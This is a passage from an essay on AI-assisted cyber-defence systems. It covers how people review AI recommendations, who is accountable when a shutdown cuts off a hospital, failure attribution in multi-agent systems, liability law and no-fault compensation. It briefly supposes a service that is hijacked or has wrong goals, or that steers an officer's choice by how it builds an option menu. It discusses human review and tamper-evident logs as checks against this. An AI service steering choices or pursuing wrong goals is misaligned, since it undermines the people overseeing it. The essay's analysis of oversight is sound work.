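Some knowledge of AI doesn't necessarily help people judge its advice. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with advice from a machine or a person. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make officers trust AI more without making them better at judging its advice.

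Reviewers are also more likely to miss harmful proposals when they are rare. In a laboratory search task that resembled baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. In a good shield, fewer than one proposal in a hundred would be harmful.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments poses a more basic challenge. On average, people working with AI performed worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task and to hurt when the AI was better. So as AI services improve, having people review each containment plan may make the average decision worse.

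That is a strong argument against human review only if accuracy is its sole purpose. Reviewers are also there in case an attacker has hijacked a service or its goals are wrong, and high average accuracy in experiments doesn't measure that risk. It makes sense to remove people from the many small, reversible decisions where they add errors, and to keep them in the few where a hostile recommendation could do lasting damage.

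### Helping people to decide well

Drexler proposed giving leaders a menu of options, which they can judge faster than a long report. But whoever writes the menu can steer the choice by leaving out options or surrounding a favourite with bad alternatives. A shield could have two independent services propose options, and always include waiting and the mildest reversible response. The officer choosing from the menu also needs a way to reject all of it and ask for another.

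Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the recommendation. This worked better than adding an explanation, but participants liked these designs least, so operators would be tempted to remove them. The designs also take time. An officer with only 30 seconds probably couldn't write down a first judgment, though one with ten minutes could.

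For faster attacks, approving playbooks in advance largely removes the selection problem, because a team with a month to review 50 entries can debate them properly. The team should also see simulations in which each entry fails, because people tend to defer to a list of sensible rules just as they do to a confident recommendation.

Reviewing incidents afterwards can catch mistakes in the playbooks, provided the reviewers examine successes as well as disasters. If the shield isolated 300 computers and no patient was harmed, staff still need to know how many of the computers were infected.

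Drills can address both rarity and lack of practice. Airport scanners sometimes insert a fictitious weapon into the image of a real bag, then reveal to the screener that it was a test. A shield could mix harmful test proposals into officers' normal work, with the actuators locked so that approving one has no effect. These tests would keep officers expecting harmful proposals and measure how often they catch them. Larger drills should bring together the companies and agencies that would have to share command in a real attack, since ICS works best among people who already know each other. Some of these drills should also switch off the AI services halfway through to test whether officers can run the response without them.

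## Who is accountable when no single system decided

Even a well-run shield will sometimes cut off a hospital that nobody has attacked. Suppose a supplier sends a legitimate update to 600 computers in a group of four hospitals, and the updated program contacts hundreds of new addresses, as a worm would. A detector reports the unusual traffic, and two assessment services each estimate an 80 percent chance of malware. The hospitals' board has approved a playbook that disconnects the whole network for two hours if both estimates exceed 75 percent, unless the duty officer cancels within 30 seconds. She doesn't, and the switches disconnect the hospitals. Ambulances divert to another town, and a patient dies on the way.

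Every component met its specification. The traffic really was unusual, and the switches acted on a valid permission. The assessors are well calibrated, so malware is present in 80 percent of the cases they rate at 80 percent. This case was among the other 20 percent, which are false alarms.

The patient's family will want someone to explain the decision, someone to pay for the harm and someone to change the shield, and these may be different people. An insurer could pay the family without understanding the playbook, and an engineer who could explain every step might have no power to change any of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that people often confuse responsibility with legal liability, and that asking only who must compensate the victims leaves out much, including who has to answer for what happened.

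### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson gave this difficulty its usual name, the problem of many hands. When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it.

Thompson did not think this excuses everyone. In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), he holds people responsible if they helped to cause an outcome and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion, and he rejects many of the usual excuses. "If I hadn't approved it, someone else would have" fails because everyone else involved could say the same. Ignorance doesn't excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. The hospitals' board could not have foreseen this update, but it could have asked how often an 80 percent rating is wrong, so it seems the right body to explain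 the decision. Thompson accepts, though, that an organization often does more harm than its members can fairly answer for, even when we add up all their faults.

Many hands is one of four barriers to accountability in computing that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described in 1996 and that Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) revisit for machine learning. The other three are treating bugs as unavoidable, blaming the computer as if it were a moral actor, and letting companies own software without being liable for it. In the hospital case, each supplier could blame the others, describe one false alarm in five as normal, say that "the system" disconnected the wards, and produce a contract that disclaims damages.

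Some philosophers think that machines can leave nobody to blame. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". We hold manufacturers and operators responsible because they can predict and control what a machine does, but if it changes its behaviour through experience, perhaps nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. If one kills civilians, it seems unfair to blame programmers who warned that it might choose the wrong target, or an officer who could not control its choice. Nobody can meaningfully punish the weapon either. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

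Neither argument fits the hospital case very well, because no component did anything surprising. The assessors made mistakes at the expected rate.

Other philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, think the gap is exaggerated. On one version of this view, people who deploy a system they can't fully predict have accepted that risk, so they are answerable for the results, much as a dog's owner is for a bite. That seems right about who owes an explanation and compensation, but it is less convincing about blame. A board that took good advice and approved a sensible playbook may owe the family both without having done anything wrong.

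In practice, blame may go to whoever was closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator takes the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, but within two weeks a front-page headline blamed the accident mainly on human error. Even the presidential commission, which described systemic problems, wrote that the equipment was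 good enough to have kept the accident minor "except for human failures".

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors decided the next year that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The duty officer is in much the same position as that driver. She had 30 seconds and two assessments that agreed. If she resembles the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions from an AI, she was unlikely to overrule them, but the log will show that she could have cancelled.

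### Degrees of responsibility

Causal responsibility, at least, can be calculated. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define the degree of responsibility of one cause for an outcome as

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before this cause became decisive. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of zero.

Suppose five assessors vote on whether to disconnect a hospital, and the majority decides.

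| Vote to disconnect | Other votes that must change before one vote is decisive | Responsibility of each assessor in the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4–1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 5–0 | 2 | 1/3 |

When an odd number n of assessors vote unanimously, the formula gives each one a responsibility of 2/(n + 1), which is 1/501 for 1,001 assessors. Adding assessors therefore reduces the responsibility of each. This is hard to avoid, because a majority vote protects the shield from one faulty assessor by ensuring that a single assessor rarely decides the outcome.

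Requiring every stage to agree doesn't dilute responsibility. In the hospital case, either assessor could have prevented the shutdown by giving a lower estimate, so each has a responsibility of 1, as does the duty officer. If the playbook had required only one high estimate, each assessor's responsibility would have been 1/2.

These numbers need not add up to 1, so a court could not use them to divide a bill. They total 3 for three assessors who win a 3–2 vote and 1⅔ for five who agree.

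However, degrees of responsibility can reveal hidden concentrations of voting power. Suppose five assessors have equal votes on paper, but three run on the same base model and always vote together. If all five vote to disconnect, the shared model has a degree of 1 because its votes decide the outcome. The other two assessors have a degree of 0 because they can never change the result. These values assume that the three can never disagree. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a similar election in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls three. The smaller voter has a degree of 1/2 because the larger one could have split their votes four to four. By the same reasoning, if the three copies could split their votes, each of the two independent assessors would also have a degree of 1/2.

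Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame, which depends on what someone knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. They add that in law, what someone should have known may matter more than what they did know. A supplier that had no way of knowing its estimates could disconnect four hospitals would therefore be less to blame than the board. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and available alternatives out of their definitions, so the definitions can't establish who acted wrongly.

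### Tracing a failure through AI agents

The calculation requires investigators to know exactly what happened and how the parts affect one another, which they often don't for systems of AI agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 such systems for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). For each failure, they looked for the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have led to success. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the logs, and each was unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels.

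The team then asked language models to do the same job. The best method for finding the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent of the time, and the best for finding the exact step, 14.2 percent. Accuracy fell as the logs grew, and the models almost never found the step in logs of more than about 90 steps.

Later methods are much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces how an error passes from one step to the next, then assesses whether repairing each suspect step would have prevented the failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) prompts newer models to attribute failures directly. The table compares results on the same collection of failures, in which short logs average about 9 steps and long ones about 29, according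 to Zheng and colleagues.

| Test | Right agent, short logs | Exact step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Exact step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best result of three methods | 51% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| Liao and colleagues | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages that Zheng and colleagues report for long logs suggest that they used only about 28, so small differences between those percentages mean little. They also found that small models often hold more information about the failing step than their answers show. A simple classifier that read one small model's internal activity found the step in 48 percent of short logs, while the model's own answers identified it in at most 14 percent. Asking a shield's services what went wrong may therefore miss information that is present in their internal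 activity.

High scores also call for some caution. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) examined three other collections of failures and found that superficial clues could give the answer away. In one set of 311 logs, a classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty step every time. Models trained on those logs scored almost 100 percent, then lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added harmless reasoning after the error.

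There may be no single right answer about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently label 289 logs. The experts disagreed about the step in up to about 60 percent of cases, and they often had different ideas of what the agents should have done.

Who gets blamed also depends on the rule used. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive mistake. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead blames a checker that missed an earlier mistake it should have caught. In the hospital case, that rule would put the blame on the duty officer. All these methods look for a step where something went wrong, so they are a poor fit for a shutdown in which every component did what its specification required.

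They could still help with redesign. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods correctly identified which agent failed most often across many logs, even though they were unreliable on any single log. Engineers can use such results to decide where to look first, but not to decide who is at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly accepts automated labels for sorting minor failures but requires a named person to make a decision before anyone assigns responsibility to an organization.

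### What the law covers

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so injured people can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence. They must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm.

The test in such a claim is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, so a supplier can't defeat the claim just by showing that its service met its specification. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products connected to the product, which partly covers interaction failures. They can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. But a manufacturer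 can generally escape liability if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, as may happen when a new kind of interaction causes it.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so the patient's family could claim but the hospitals could not recover their lost income. The directive also covers mainly products, whereas the 75 percent threshold was the board's decision. A claim about that decision would usually require proving negligence under national law. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier, partly by letting courts presume a link between a defendant's fault and what an AI system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement.

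If a government runs the shield, the family may have no claim. In the United States, people can sue the federal government for negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy discretion. The Supreme Court clarified this limit in 1988, in a case about a baby who caught polio from a vaccine. It let the baby's family sue over allegations that regulators had licensed the vaccine without the required test data, because officials have no discretion to break a mandatory rule.

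Under that test, choosing what goes into a playbook would probably be immune, but ignoring it probably would not. Immunity would be strongest in cases like the hospital's, where everyone followed the playbook. The SAFETY Act of 2002 also protects some suppliers by capping the liability of companies that sell approved anti-terrorism technology, because Congress feared that lawsuits would keep useful products off the market.

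One argument for legal immunity is that an official who expects a lawsuit after every false alarm may hesitate during a real attack. But security chiefs already have reason to set the alarm threshold too low, and immunity would give them another.

### Officers, records and compensation

Thompson proposes naming people in advance who must watch for flaws in an organization's design and correct them or recommend corrections. If they fail to do so, everyone knows whom to blame, even when many others contributed to the disaster. British banking has had a similar rule since 2016. Each senior manager has a written list of responsibilities, and regulators can punish a manager who did not take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

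A shield could have such an officer for its playbooks, who would explain wrongful shutdowns and could suspend an entry. Without the power to suspend entries, the officer would take the blame for shutdowns they couldn't prevent. Thompson wants overseers to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these goals conflict, because much of the necessary knowledge comes from working closely with the people they oversee.

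The officer can't explain much without good records. Chen and colleagues tested models on 220 failures. With only the agents' outputs, the models found the exact step that went wrong in 17 percent of cases. This rose to 30 percent when they also had the inputs, instructions and system design, and to 33 percent when they could rerun the system to test possible causes. A shield should therefore record what each service received as well as what it returned.

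The records also have to survive people who would prefer to change them. One method gives every record a digital fingerprint calculated from its own contents and the previous fingerprint:

fingerprint(n) = H(record n, fingerprint(n − 1))

H is a function whose output changes completely if anyone alters its input. Someone who edits the duty officer's response afterwards also has to recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the change. An outside body that receives the latest fingerprint every minute will notice the new values. This reveals tampering, but it can't show that a record was accurate when the system wrote it, or that the system recorded everything.

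For payment, the simplest remedy is joint liability, which the revised directive allows. The family can claim the full amount from any company liable for the harm, and the liable companies then argue among themselves about who pays what. This removes the need to find a single culprit and gives each supplier a reason to check how its service behaves alongside the others. But the richest company may pay for mistakes that were mostly someone else's, and small suppliers may leave the market. Most countries with nuclear power go further and make the plant's operator solely liable, regardless of fault, with compulsory insurance. The same rule could apply to the operator of a hospital shield, so that the family would always know whom to claim from.

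All of this still requires a liable party, and in the hospital case there may not be one. No-fault compensation drops that requirement. Vaccines are a good precedent because they protect almost everyone and seriously harm a few people, sometimes without any defect. The US Congress set up a no-fault scheme for them in 1986, after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents funds the scheme. A table lists injuries and time limits, and if an injury appears within its limit, the scheme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The scheme has paid out more than $5 billion. A shield's table might list a missed dialysis session during a shutdown.

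Other schemes are much less generous. Britain pays a fixed £120,000, and only to people with at least 60 percent disablement. The separate American scheme that covers Covid-19 vaccines has a one-year deadline for claims and no such table for those vaccines. It has received more than 10,000 claims and paid a tiny fraction of them. If a government gave a shield legal immunity and offered this kind of scheme in exchange, most of the injured would get nothing.

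Who pays the compensation also affects how the shield works. If the operator pays for each wrongful shutdown, the people who set the alarm threshold have a financial reason not to set it too low. If taxpayers pay, the victims get the same money, but the operator has no new reason to be careful.

Compensation without fault can also mean that nobody investigates. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, but they force companies to hand over documents. A shield would need an independent body that can do the same, like the boards that investigate air accidents without assigning blame. Thompson is wary of inquiries that avoid blame. He criticizes the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for declining to judge individuals, because he thinks an analysis that ignores individual responsibility is a poor guide for future officials. An investigation could meet his objection by stating who decided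 what and leaving punishment to someone else.

Vaccine schemes are also easier to fund than a shield scheme would be, because vaccine injuries are rare and largely independent of each other. The fund collects a little from every dose and pays a fairly steady stream of claims. A shield fund might pay nothing for ten years and then face thousands of claims from one night. Small fees could not cover that, so a government would have to guarantee the payments.
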